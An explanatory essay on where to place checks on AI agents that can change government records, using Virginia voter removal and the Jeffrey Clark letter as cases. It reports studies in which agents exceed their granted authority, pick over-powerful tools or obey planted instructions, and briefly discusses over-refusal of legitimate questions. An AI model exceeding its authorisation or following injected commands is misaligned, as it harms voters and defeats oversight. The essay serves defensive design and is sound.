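# Drafting versus executing: where to check AI agents that can change government records

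## What separates drafting from executing in a government computer system

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent connects such a model to other software, so that the model's output can search a database, send a message or change a file. Government offices keep much of their information about people in databases, and on many questions officials treat one database as the authoritative source, which engineers call the system of record. The voter file is one example. The *Voting and Elections* title of the U.S. Code requires every state that registers voters to keep a single computerized list, and makes it the official list for all federal elections.

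An agent connected to a system of record can help an official by drafting or by executing. Drafting means producing text, code or a list that has no effect until someone else acts on it. Executing means taking the step that changes a record, moves money or sends a binding order. Most such help is ordinary office work, but the distinction matters in the rare case when someone wants help taking or keeping political power unlawfully.

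*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, because permission to act directly removes a chance for someone to review the action first. In FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*, Jason Truppi, a retired FBI agent who founded ForceMetrics, argues that government AI is already moving from finding information to starting actions inside agencies' systems. He doesn't say how many systems do this.

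### How text becomes a changed record

A language model cannot change a record by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the programmer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured block that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The programmer's application reads the block, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model as text. The model then writes another call or a final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, but the model still only makes the request.

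The gap between the call and the operation is a natural place for a control. In Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, a page from a programming course, the application validates each request before carrying it out. TYPO3's *Tool/function calling*, the developer documentation for an open-source publishing system, describes a stricter control that suspends the run for approval whenever a tool "declares a write effect". If a programmer forgets to declare that a tool changes data, the call goes through without approval.

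The application runs each operation under an account, and the account's permissions determine what the operation can do. Read access lets an account view data, and write access lets it change data or code. Administrator rights usually also let the holder change other accounts' permissions, and sometimes alter the software or its logs. These rights are an example of privileged permissions, which few accounts hold and which allow wide or hard-to-undo changes. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, adds a level between read and full write access. This level, called "constrained write", covers tools that can change things only through a restricted interface.

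A user's account may be able to do more than the law allows the user to do. For example, a clerk's account may be able to cancel any registration in the county, even though the law lets the clerk cancel only some of them. An AI agent running under that account would be able to do everything the account can, although its grant, the set of actions someone has authorised it to take, may be much smaller. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends assessing both what a system is allowed to do and what it can cause.

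A pending change is a proposal that the system has stored but not applied. A change is committed once the system has applied it, and every other program that reads the record then gets the new value.

### One removal in five steps

Suppose an official in a state election office wants its AI agent to help remove voters from the rolls. The agent is hypothetical, but the process described here is Virginia's. According to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Annual List Maintenance Report* (2025), the department receives lists of people who have died, moved or lost the right to vote, compares them with the voter file, and sends likely matches to the general registrars, the local officials responsible for registration in each of the state's 133 counties and cities. The registrar either approves a match, which cancels the voter's registration, or rejects it, which leaves the voter list unchanged.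 The state cancelled 340,394 registrations in the year to August 2025 and had about 6.3 million registered voters in early September.

The official starts by asking what the law allows. The agent explains that federal law, in the same title of the U.S. Code, lets officials remove a voter's name from the list at the voter's request, when the voter dies, after a criminal conviction or a finding of mental incapacity if state law so provides, or after a move, which has its own procedure of notices and waiting. Failure to vote is not enough by itself. The agent has changed no records so far. It has only given the official information that a colleague or the statute book could have supplied, and everyone who could have prevented a removal before the question was asked still can.

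The official then asks for a query, an instruction in a database language that retrieves the records meeting certain conditions. This one has to match names on a list of recent felony convictions with names in the voter file, and the results depend on how strict the matching is. When Virginia compares its file with another state's, the Virginia Department of Elections generally requires the Social Security number (or its last four digits), full date of birth, first name and last name to match. A query that matched only name and date of birth would also catch strangers who share both. The draft therefore already contains a decision about whom to suspect, and fewer officials can read it than could read a memo, but it still has no effect. The official can discard it, a programmer can correct it, and nobody can run it without read access to both lists.

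Running the query produces a list that marks particular people for removal, possibly with their personal data attached. If the agent runs it, the agent makes a tool call to the system of record but only reads from it. The voter file does not change, which is why a tool call does not always count as executing. Whoever controls the accounts could have prevented the list from being created by withholding read access, and the official can still decide not to act on it.

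A correct query can still produce a wrong list, because the underlying records may contain errors. The Virginia Department of Elections' *List Maintenance* (2025), a chapter of the handbook for registrars, warns that felony information is not always accurate, for reasons such as clerical error and identity theft. A list can also have consequences even if the person or program that made it has no write access. Fulton County (2026), the Georgia county that contains most of Atlanta, includes challenged voters among the items its election staff process, so an outsider with a list of names may be able to get officials to work on it.

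Loading the names into a queue for approval is the first step that writes to the system. Virginia's registrars work from such a queue, called the Hopper. No voter's registration has changed yet, because the changes are still pending and each registrar can reject the matches for his or her own locality. A registrar can also ask the department to research a conviction before deciding.

But adding a record to a queue can itself have consequences. Virginia's registrars must act within 30 days on the information that the department sends them, so whoever adds a record to the Hopper creates a duty for a registrar. When motor-vehicle records indicate that a voter is not a citizen, the registrar mails a notice of pending cancellation, and the system automatically cancels the registration if the voter does not respond within 21 days. The voter can stop the cancellation if the letter arrives and the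 voter reads it.

The last step commits the batch to the statewide voter file. In Virginia, approval and commit are a single step, because the system cancels the registration when the registrar approves the match. An agent with a registrar's approval rights could add matches to the queue and approve them with nobody else involved. It might not need the queue, since the Virginia Department of Elections also gives registrars a "Change Status" screen where they can cancel one voter's registration directly.

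A specification for Los Angeles County's voter registration system describes what happens when staff commit a cancellation. A staff member with the right access enters a reason, and the software removes the voter from the roll of eligible voters and puts their name in another queue for a notice. The notice goes out after the removal, as it does for most cancellations in Virginia.

From then on people can only reverse the change, and that may not happen before the next election. The voter can complain or appeal to the circuit court, and the registrar can correct a mistake. Someone else may also notice the mistake before the voter does. The Election Assistance Commission's *Best Practices*, published by the federal agency that supports election offices, recommends that a second staff member compare new entries with the source documents, preferably before any notices go out. It also describes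 a 2019 case in Iowa, where a monitoring service showed an unusual number of inactivated voters in one county. (An inactive voter is still on the list but generally has to confirm an address before voting.) When asked about the figures, county staff realised they had misread returned postcards, and the county reinstated more than 100 people.

### A scale with one sharp point

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes AI agency as a continuum, and the help in the voter-file example does grow by degrees. As the work goes on, it needs more access, and fewer people remain who can stop it. But the commit is a much sharper change than the rest because it reverses what happens if nobody acts. Until then the voter stays on the list by default, and afterward the voter stays off it. The burden moves from the person who wanted the removal, who had to find a registrar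 willing to approve it, to the voter, who has to find out what happened and persuade someone to act.

Virginia's 21-day rule moves the point where drafting becomes executing. Once the notice is mailed, inaction leads to removal, although the software still shows the change as pending. An office deciding where to put a check would do better to identify when inaction starts to work against the voter than to rely on the "pending" label.

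Code can be a draft or an action, depending on whether it runs and what access it has. A script that would cancel ten thousand registrations is a draft while it sits in a file. Running it cancels them all if the account has write access and fails if the account can only read. The more steps an office automates, the earlier a draft becomes an action. Many offices, for example, have software that runs certain files on a schedule, so saving a file in the right folder may be the last step a person or agent needs to take.

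A tool call to cancel a voter registration may contain the same words whether the application sends it to a queue or straight to the voter file. An auditor therefore has to check the application and the account as well as the call to tell whether the agent drafted the cancellation or executed it.

### Records that create a status and records that report one

How much a committed change matters also depends on whether the record creates a legal status or only reports one. Under the Torrens system of land registration, which several countries use, the entry in the register makes the buyer the owner. A personnel database usually only reports an appointment that was made by a signed decision.

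A voter file both reports facts and creates a legal status. The Virginia Department of Elections' *Glossary of Terms* defines registration as a requirement on a person "otherwise eligible to vote". Eligibility depends on facts such as age, citizenship and residence, which a database entry cannot change, but the entry is what makes someone registered. When a registrar cancels a registration, selecting "deceased" or "felon" as the reason reports a death or a court conviction but cannot cause one. A false reason can still take a living, eligible person off the list.

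That person may learn of it only at the polling place, where federal law provides a partial remedy. Poll workers must offer a provisional ballot to anyone who is missing from the list but declares that he or she is registered and eligible. Officials hold the ballot until they have checked it, and they must count it if they find that the person is eligible under state law. Some voters will not get a provisional ballot, because a poll worker does not know the rule and turns them away or because they give up and go home.

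For those who do cast one, the outcome depends largely on which records officials check. According to Virginia's glossary, the decision rests on the person's registration status, which is the entry in dispute. If officials consult only the current entry, a wrongful cancellation can lead them to reject the ballot. They can do better by checking the entry's history, since Virginia's system logs every change and the state keeps each cancelled record, with the reason for cancellation, for at least four years.

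So a false report, unlike a status-creating entry, can be checked against evidence outside the database, such as a court file or a voter who is plainly alive. Until officials use that evidence to correct the record, other systems keep treating it as true. An official whom a personnel database wrongly shows as dismissed may lose pay, building access and a login on the same day without having been lawfully dismissed.

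### Chokepoints and the question of where to check

A chokepoint task is a step that an attempt to seize power requires and that few people or systems can perform. Explaining the law on voter removal is not a chokepoint task, because any election lawyer can do it. Writing the query is not one either, because many programmers can do it. The information behind a list is also partly open, because the U.S. Code requires states to let the public inspect most records of how they maintain their voter lists.

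The commit is a better candidate, but how good a candidate depends on who holds the permissions. Virginia's ordinary route divides the approvals among 133 localities, so a wrongful statewide purge would need many registrars to agree or to stop looking. The state also has a much faster route, which its handbook describes as automated. In January 2025 the Virginia Department of Elections used it to cancel 221,072 registrations, nearly two thirds of the year's total. These voters had not answered a notice and had then shown no activity through two federal general elections, and federal law provides for their removal. Still, whoever can start that process, or alter the data that feeds it, is far closer to a chokepoint than any single registrar.

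When an AI system's help could serve an unlawful attempt to take or keep power, scrutiny could fall on the text people request, on irreversible actions and privileged permissions, or on both. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, would check actions. Software outside the model would compare the authority each action uses with the authority the user granted, under the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task needs.

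Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* raises the concern that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. People who want to check requested documents as well can cite this concern and add that some of those officials refused when they were asked to write a document. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want the agent itself to refuse. They argue that before a government gives its most coercive work to AI agents, it should have to show that those agents will not break a core set of laws, even if the officials they serve order them to.

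## The case for checking actions and permissions instead of text

AI companies usually try to make a model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests. Li and Zhao argue that this works for chatbots but not for agents, because the harm an agent can do comes from its actions rather than from what it writes.

### Where the harm lies

When a chatbot writes a defamatory article, the harm is in the text and doesn't depend on who asked for the article or what software surrounds the model. Li and Zhao write this harm as h_c(out(a)), where out(a) is the text of the model's response and h_c is a function that rates how harmful a text is. Since the text is the function's only input, a developer can collect examples, label them harmful or harmless, and train a model to recognise the difference. Refusing the request also prevents the harm, because no one receives the text.

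The harm from an action depends on things outside the text. Li and Zhao use auth(a) for the authority an action exercises and A for the authority the user granted. An agent stays within bounds when auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning the grant covers everything the action does. The source of the instruction also matters, because an attacker can plant a command in a web page or an uploaded file.

Suppose a Virginia registrar has checked 40 felony convictions against court records and asks an agent to cancel those 40 registrations. The agent's permission, A, then covers only those 40 named registrations, for one stated reason. If the agent cancels a 41st, its tool call differs from the others only in the voter's ID number, which doesn't show that the call is wrong. Only a person or program with the list can tell. Li and Zhao therefore want software between the agent and the voter file to hold the list and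 check each call against it.

### What a refusal score leaves out

According to Li and Zhao, the prevailing way to score an agent is to ask whether it refuses malicious requests and complies with benign ones. Each response earns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score therefore depends on only two facts: whether the agent refused, and whether the tester had labelled the request malicious. Li and Zhao would record three coordinates instead, each of them a yes or a no:

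- Competence (C): the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint (R): auth(a) ⊆ A.
- Resistance (B): the action does not obey adversarial control, which can come from a malicious request or a planted instruction.

They call an action aligned only if all three conditions hold (C ∧ R ∧ B). The registrar's request shows how this definition differs from the refusal score.

| What the agent does | Refusal score | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
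|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the 40 registrations | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels the 40 and 300 others with similar names | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Declines the request | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

The refusal score gives full marks to the agent that wrongly cancelled 300 registrations, because the request was benign and the agent complied. More test cases wouldn't fix this, since auth(a) is not an input to the score. Training for a better refusal score can even backfire. In one of Li and Zhao's earlier experiments, a model trained to resist attacks deleted accounts that the version without that training refused to delete.

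*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the restraint of ten models by giving them 600 requests about email, online shopping and files. For each request, the model had to choose from a menu of 20 "skills". Several could usually do the job, and the right answer was the least powerful one that would work. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the requests, mostly by choosing a more powerful skill than necessary.

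Li and Zhao think convenience explains much of this. A narrow tool usually needs more inputs than a broad one. In an election office, a tool that cancels one registration might need a voter's number and a reason, while a bulk tool might need only an instruction to cancel every match. In a second *FORTIS* test, the models had to pick tools for a skill they had already received. When a broader tool needed fewer inputs, they failed between 75% and 97.8% of the time. An office could avoid this particular failure by not giving its agent the bulk tool.

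Li and Zhao's argument rests on *FORTIS*, which they co-authored, and two other studies of their own. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, then ran four recent models on every task in several configurations. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its instructions had not authorised. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that the agent had done only what it was authorised to do.

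In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible in every task, their figures measure how agents behave when no outside check stops them, which is the situation Li and Zhao want to end. The tasks were short and came from offices, shops and households, so the rates may not apply to a government database.

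### Least privilege and the second key

The remedy Li and Zhao propose is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing systems that many people share. One is least privilege, which means giving every program and every user only the permissions they need. This limits the damage from an accident or mistake. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

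In their example, an airline reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but can't print the full passenger list. If the police ask for that list, the request has to go to a manager with the authority to decide. The airline has made sure that no reservation agent can grant an improper request for the list, without trying to work out which agents would give in to one.

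Another principle is separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder mention bank safe-deposit boxes and the rule that two people must each give the correct command before a nuclear weapon fires. Offices apply the same idea through separation of duties, which means that no single person or agent can both propose and complete a sensitive action. Virginia's ordinary route for removing voters works this way, with the state department proposing matches and a local registrar approving them. An agent that could do both could remove voters without anyone else's approval.

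Permissions that change other permissions need the most care. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to learn whether someone could read a file, one has to check whether they have access, whether they can change who has access, and whether they can change who may make that change. An election worker who lacks permission to cancel registrations but can edit accounts may be able to grant themselves that permission within a minute.

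### A fixed check on every privileged action

Least privilege needs something to enforce it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to check every access to every object and to deny access unless a rule permits it. Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory apply this to AI agents in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026). They have scientific research in mind, but their design would work the same way in an election office.

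In this design, the model proposes an action by choosing from a fixed list of action types and filling in the details. A small program that contains no AI then takes the action, its details and the context, and returns either "allow" or "deny". If the answer is "allow", another trusted program executes the action.

For the voter file, one action type could be "cancel registration", with a voter number, a reason and a reference to the evidence. The rule might allow a cancellation only if the voter is on an approved list, a matching court record exists, someone other than the requester has approved the match, and the day's total of cancellations is below a limit. A programmer could write this rule in ordinary code that other people can read and test. The code gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the agent's explanation is.

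A second AI model in the same position would be easier to fool. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a language model reads its instructions and everything else as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably verify who wrote which part. Databases once had a similar weakness, because text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data through separate channels, which worked better than filtering for suspicious wording.

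The guarantee holds only if the check covers every way the agent can change the record. A rule on Virginia's approval queue would achieve little if the agent could also open the screen where registrars cancel a single registration directly.

The rule can also become too broad when a system translates it into technical permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. If the system turns this into a general credential for sending mail, the mail server can verify the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to a stranger. An election office makes the same mistake when it approves 40 cancellations and then runs the agent under an account that can cancel any registration in the county.

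Actions can each stay within their limit but together exceed what was granted. Suppose an agent may cancel 500 registrations a day and passes the work to ten sub-agents, each with the same limit. Together they could cancel 5,000 a day without any of them exceeding its limit. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared quota from which each agent must reserve its part before acting. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified limits on combined actions and enforcement of the rules while the agent runs as the field's two main unresolved gaps.

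Bhattarai and Vu concede that their design enforces only the policies that people write, and that it doesn't prevent harm from authorised actions. A user who is allowed to send email can still send harmful email. In Li and Zhao's terms, a fixed check can test restraint but not the part of resistance that concerns malicious user requests, which still requires somebody to judge what the user is trying to do.

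### Text is plentiful and permission is scarce

The argument so far concerns agents that make mistakes or follow planted instructions. People who favour checking actions can add a political argument when the concern is an attempt to take or keep power unlawfully.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, an essay about the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, observe that a president's orders often have no effect until they change what civil servants do. Civil servants are numerous and usually outlast presidents, which slows sudden change. If AI agents replaced them, a leader could turn a welfare programme against one group by changing a single prompt.

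Schneier and Sanders don't discuss the difference between drafting and executing, and they propose gradual adoption with public oversight. But the danger they describe comes mainly from AI that acts. If an agent only drafts an order to purge the voter rolls, registrars still have to carry it out, and they can ask questions, delay or refuse. An agent with write access and approval rights can purge the rolls without them. On this view, an office removes that safeguard when it grants those permissions, whatever the agent has written before then.

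Checking text also means guessing why people ask. A student writing about voter suppression, a journalist investigating a purge and a lawyer preparing to challenge one may all ask how a state could remove voters quickly and what legal justification it would offer. Someone planning a purge would ask the same questions, often in the same words.

This makes filtering hard, as an example with invented numbers shows. If one in every 100,000 such questions came from a plotter, and a filter flagged 90% of plotters' questions and 1% of everyone else's, it would flag about 1,000 innocent questions per 100,000 and still miss one in ten of the plotters' questions. If the company then refused every flagged question, most of the people it turned away would be trying to understand or prevent abuse.

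Executed actions are not rare either, as Virginia's yearly cancellations show. But a check at execution can rely on a death record, a court record or an unanswered notice instead of a guess about why someone asked. The law specifies which evidence is enough.

Refusing text also achieves less than refusing access, because text is much easier to get elsewhere. A plotter who gets a refusal from one model can try another, download a model and run it privately, or pay a lawyer. Write access to Virginia's voter file has to come from one of the few people who can grant it, or from a break-in.

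This argument is stronger for a general explanation of election law than for a query that an agent has written for one state's database after reading its tables. The need for permission is also an obstacle only if the people planning the abuse don't already have it.

### Can training teach an agent its limits?

Li and Zhao go further than recommending an outside check, claiming that action safety "cannot be installed in weights", the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They reason that a model works out its response from its input. If the input doesn't include the agent's permissions, an agent allowed to cancel registrations and one allowed only to propose cancellations would receive the same text. The same model would then tend to respond the same way for both, and a response that cancelled a registration would be wrong for the agent allowed only to propose it.

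That is correct when the grant is missing from the input, but a programmer can add it. The second *FORTIS* test did something similar by giving each model the full document for its assigned skill, which stated in plain language what the skill allowed and what its limits were. The models still failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of 1,543 requests. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had the information they needed but treated it as advice.

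This result is a good reason to put the check outside the model, but it doesn't support the claim that the information is absent. The test was also stricter than auth(a) ⊆ A. It counted a model as over-privileged for choosing any tool outside the smallest low-privilege set that could do the job, even a tool that the document permitted. The failures also include cases where the model gave no usable answer. The share of choices that broke a stated limit may therefore be lower than the failure rate.

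Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model by rewarding it for completing tasks and penalising it for using more authority than the task needed. On 500 tasks held out from training, the share of runs in which the model succeeded but exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The model also completed more tasks, so it hadn't simply learned to do less.

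The improvement barely carried over to an outside benchmark that tests whether a model switches to a more powerful tool after a weaker one fails. The rate of excess there was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. An explicit instruction about privilege lowered the trained model's rate to 37.9% and the untrained model's to 41.2%. When Tu and Tu trained the model further on tasks like those in the benchmark, its rate fell to 38.05% even without the instruction. They had picked the best of three training runs. They conclude that training should complement permission checks, not replace them.

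These experiments are consistent with a weaker claim than Li and Zhao's. Bhattarai and Vu state that training can lower the rate of violations but can't guarantee that none will happen. If an agent handled Virginia's 340,394 cancellations one at a time and exceeded its authority in only 0.79% of them, it would do so about 2,700 times a year. A well-trained agent would still be worth having, because the outside check would block it less often and it would do less damage through any gap in the check.

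Li and Zhao are less categorical in places. In the heading of one of their two central claims, they call safe action "hard to learn", and they list as an open problem identifying the safety properties that do belong in the model because the harm is in its output.

### Who writes the grant

They list seven open problems in all. The others include how to trace an instruction through several tools, how many legitimate actions a check may block by mistake, and how a grant passes from an agent to its sub-agents. The most serious problem for their argument is how to specify A when the task is open-ended. An outside check compares an action with the grant, so if nobody can say what the grant is, the check lacks the same information that the model lacked.

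This happens often because people give agents goals and let them work out the steps. Zhou and Zhang note that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, since the agent may discover what it needs only after seeing some results. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs only read access to a code repository for one task, but must then repair a failing build, which requires write access. The work would stop if the agent had permission only for the first task, but granting permission for everything it might ever do would defeat the purpose of limiting its permissions.

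Software could work out which permissions to grant from the wording of the task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to do this for an invented company. On 100 test tasks, it gave at least one unnecessary permission 23% of the time and withheld at least one necessary permission 21% of the time. A larger general-purpose model withheld necessary permissions less often (11%) but gave unnecessary ones more often (42%). Letting the agent set its own permissions would be circular, because the check would compare the agent's actions with limits it had set itself.

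*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a design in which a language model drafts a short-lived grant of authority for each task, and a fixed program validates the grant before any action takes effect. The grant can narrow the user's existing authority but never widen it, which limits the damage from a bad grant. This limit is useful when the user is a junior clerk, but much weaker when the user is an official who can already start a statewide removal.

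Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages. The agent first gets permission to explore, then makes a plan from what it learns and separately requests any further permissions the plan requires. An election office could first give its agent read access to find possible matches. Once a registrar had approved particular cancellations, the office could let the agent cancel only those registrations, listed by name, so the task would no longer be open-ended.

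Voter removal is also easier to specify than most office work, since federal law lists the permitted grounds and the procedure to follow when a voter moves. Other powerful actions, such as dismissing an official or releasing public money, often have legal conditions too, and a programmer could turn some of those into rules. The rules would have to come from the law rather than from whoever is using the agent, because an official who can rewrite the grant can satisfy auth(a) ⊆ A while breaking the law.

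Even a grant that follows the law depends on earlier work. Suppose the 40 felony matches came from a query that compared only names and dates of birth, so some of the 40 are the wrong people. A fixed check for a matching court record would allow all 40 cancellations if it defined a match the same way. The mistake would be in the query, which was only a draft when the agent wrote it.

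## The case for checking requested documents as well

People who also want checks on requested documents accept most of the case for permission checks. They too would put a fixed rule between an agent and the voter file, but they object that a check on the last step can come too late. A draft such as the faulty felony query can determine the outcome before that check happens, and some documents take legal effect without touching a database.

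### Documents that are legal acts

People use some sentences to do things rather than describe them, and J. L. Austin calls these sentences performative in *John Austin on performative utterances*. Someone who writes "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will is making a gift. These sentences take effect only in the right circumstances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has promised nothing. Similarly, an unsigned order may contain every word needed to dismiss an official without dismissing anyone.

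The US Supreme Court had to decide in 1803 when such words take effect. President John Adams had signed a commission, the document that confers an office, making William Marbury a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia. The secretary of state had sealed it, but nobody delivered it before Adams's term ended. The new secretary of state, James Madison, withheld it, and Marbury sued. In *Marbury v. Madison*, the Court held that the president makes the appointment by signing the commission, that the secretary completes the commission by sealing it, and that delivery is unnecessary. According to the summary in the official U.S. Reports, the president could not revoke the appointment after signing the commission and sending it for sealing, because a justice of the peace was not removable at will. Marbury never got his commission, because the Court also held that it had no power to order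 Madison to deliver it in a case brought directly to the Court.

Under a statute that appears in Teaching American History's edition of *Marbury v. Madison*, the secretary of state made out a commission, the president signed it, and only then could the secretary seal it. An AI system that prepared commissions would take over only the first of these jobs. Its draft would have no force without the president's signature, which, according to the opinion, "gives force and effect to the commission".

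Checking only an agent's actions can miss errors in the documents it drafts for officials to sign. The draft already contains the name, the office and any stated reasons, and the official's signature makes all of it binding, including anything he or she overlooked. Signing on paper also involves no software that could compare the order with a list. If an agent can apply the official's electronic signature, it can draft and execute the order by itself, so an office should treat access to that signature as a privileged permission.

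Protecting a personnel database doesn't solve this problem, because an improper appointment has already taken place by the time a clerk records it there. The clerk may also have little room to object. The Court wrote that once the president has signed, the secretary acts "under the authority of law, and not by the instructions of the president", and so has to seal and record the commission. An unlawful order creates no such duty, but the clerk first has to recognise it as unlawful.

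Other letters put pressure on people without changing anyone's legal status. In early 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for Washington, wrote to Georgetown University's law school that his office would not hire its students while it taught "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He needed no write access to any government record to send the letter. The dean called it an unconstitutional threat. According to Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026), the city's Office of Disciplinary Counsel, which prosecutes lawyers for misconduct, charged Martin over the letter in March 2026, and in November a federal judge refused to take the case away from the local disciplinary board. Nobody has yet ruled on the charges.

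### The letter to Georgia

The second argument for checking documents is that drafting used to be a safeguard. Someone planning an unlawful project needed lawyers and clerks to write the documents, and any of them could refuse, ask questions or warn others. A letter that Jeffrey Clark drafted in December 2020 is a well-documented test of this idea.

Clark was running the Justice Department's Civil Division at the time. According to the *Report and Recommendation of the Board on Professional Responsibility* (2025), which contains the D.C. board's findings in his disciplinary case, he had no role in the department's election investigations. Attorney General William Barr had announced on December 1 that those investigations had found no fraud large enough to change the result. When Barr left later that month, Jeffrey Rosen became acting attorney general and Richard Donoghue took over the deputy's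 duties.

On December 27, President Donald Trump spoke to Rosen and Donoghue by phone for about 90 minutes. Rosen told him that the department couldn't and wouldn't change the outcome of the election. Trump answered that he didn't expect it to, but wanted it to "just say the election was corrupt" and leave the rest to him and the Republican congressmen. The two men told him that the department's investigations did not support such a statement.

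At 4:40 the next afternoon, Clark emailed them a draft letter to Georgia's governor and legislative leaders, on the department's letterhead and with spaces for all three men's signatures. He wrote that the department had "identified significant concerns that may have impacted the outcome of the election" in several states, including Georgia, and recommended that Georgia's legislature meet in special session, investigate, and if necessary appoint presidential electors itself. The governor had already certified electors for Joe Biden, and Congress was due to count the votes on January 6. Clark proposed sending similar letters to other states.

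Donoghue replied a little over an hour later that there was "no chance" he would sign the letter "or anything remotely like this". He knew of nothing to support the claim about significant concerns, and he didn't think the department should advise a state legislature on how to choose electors. He and Rosen repeated this to Clark in person that evening. Clark said he had seen allegations in court filings, in the news and on the internet.

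Over the next few days Clark received a classified briefing, which included no evidence that anyone had tampered with ballots or data. Rosen gave him the phone number of the US attorney in Atlanta, who had led the investigation of one of the allegations that most concerned Clark, but Clark never called. On January 2 he told Rosen and Donoghue that Trump had offered him Rosen's job and that they could avoid the change by signing, but they refused again.

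Clark told Rosen the next day that he would accept the job. Donoghue then phoned all but one of the assistant attorneys general, who run the department's divisions, and everyone on the call said they would resign if Trump appointed Clark. In the Oval Office that evening, the White House counsel and his deputy said they would resign too. After about two and a half hours, Trump decided appointing Clark was not worth "the breakage". Rosen kept his job and the department never sent the letter.

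### Where the misconduct began

People who would check only actions can count this as a success. The draft existed for six days and had no effect in Georgia, because two officials who had to sign it knew it was false. But they could block the letter only while they kept their jobs. If Trump had made Clark acting attorney general, Clark could have sent it himself.

The Office of Disciplinary Counsel charged Clark in mid-2022. According to States United's *Backgrounder*, a hearing committee found in August 2024 that he had attempted dishonesty "with truly extraordinary recklessness" and recommended suspending his law licence for two years. In July 2025, the D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility concluded that he had known the letter was false. A majority recommended disbarment, while two members preferred a three-year suspension. The Board also found that the disciplinary office had failed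 to prove a separate charge of attempting to interfere seriously with the administration of justice.

Clark argued that a proposal his superiors could still reject can't be false or dishonest. The Board agreed only about the first draft, which he emailed on December 28, because at that point he was sharing his own view of the facts. The Board found that his misconduct was to keep pressing for the letter after Rosen and Donoghue had told him that it misstated the department's findings.

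The Board applied the criminal law of attempt, which requires a person to go beyond preparation and come within "dangerous proximity" of the intended result. It concluded that Clark had come that close, because the department would have sent the letter if the others in the Oval Office had not changed Trump's mind. Clark objected that nobody had ever disciplined a lawyer over an unsent letter. The Board answered that the rule against attempted dishonesty was clear without a precedent.

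The Board therefore drew the line between drafting and executing. This supports scrutiny before the signature, since Clark could break a rule without anyone signing anything, but it gives much less support to forbidding the draft itself.

The current Justice Department thinks that even this goes too far. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the department asks a federal court to stop the case, arguing that government lawyers will give less candid advice if a local authority can punish them for internal drafts. It adds that drafts commonly contain statements that reviewers will revise. It also compares Clark with Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer who received a one-year suspension after pleading guilty to altering a document used to obtain a surveillance warrant. The department argues that Clark's letter, unlike Clinesmith's document, harmed nobody.

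The point about candour also applies to AI. Officials sometimes need to see a bad idea on paper before they can reject it, and they may stop testing ideas if their software reports every draft. But the Board concluded that Clark knew the letter claimed findings the department had not made. The department misdescribes this offence as a disagreement with colleagues.

The D.C. Court of Appeals, which makes the final decision, had not ruled by late November 2026, according to Raw Story's *Once-indicted Trump DOJ official has epic meltdown* (2026). A criminal case against Clark in Georgia had been dismissed a year earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Jeff Clark’s yearslong disbarment fight tests reach of DC Bar* notes that the federal suit could end the disciplinary case before the D.C. court rules. Attorneys general in 20 states oppose the suit and warn that it would put federal lawyers beyond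 the reach of local discipline, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*.

### When nobody has to agree to write

The Clark episode is weaker evidence than it first appears that unwilling drafters are a check. The letter needed only one lawyer willing to draft it, and Clark, by his own account, put it together quickly. If an AI system had refused to help him, he could still have written the same letter. The refusals that mattered came from people who would have had to speak for the department.

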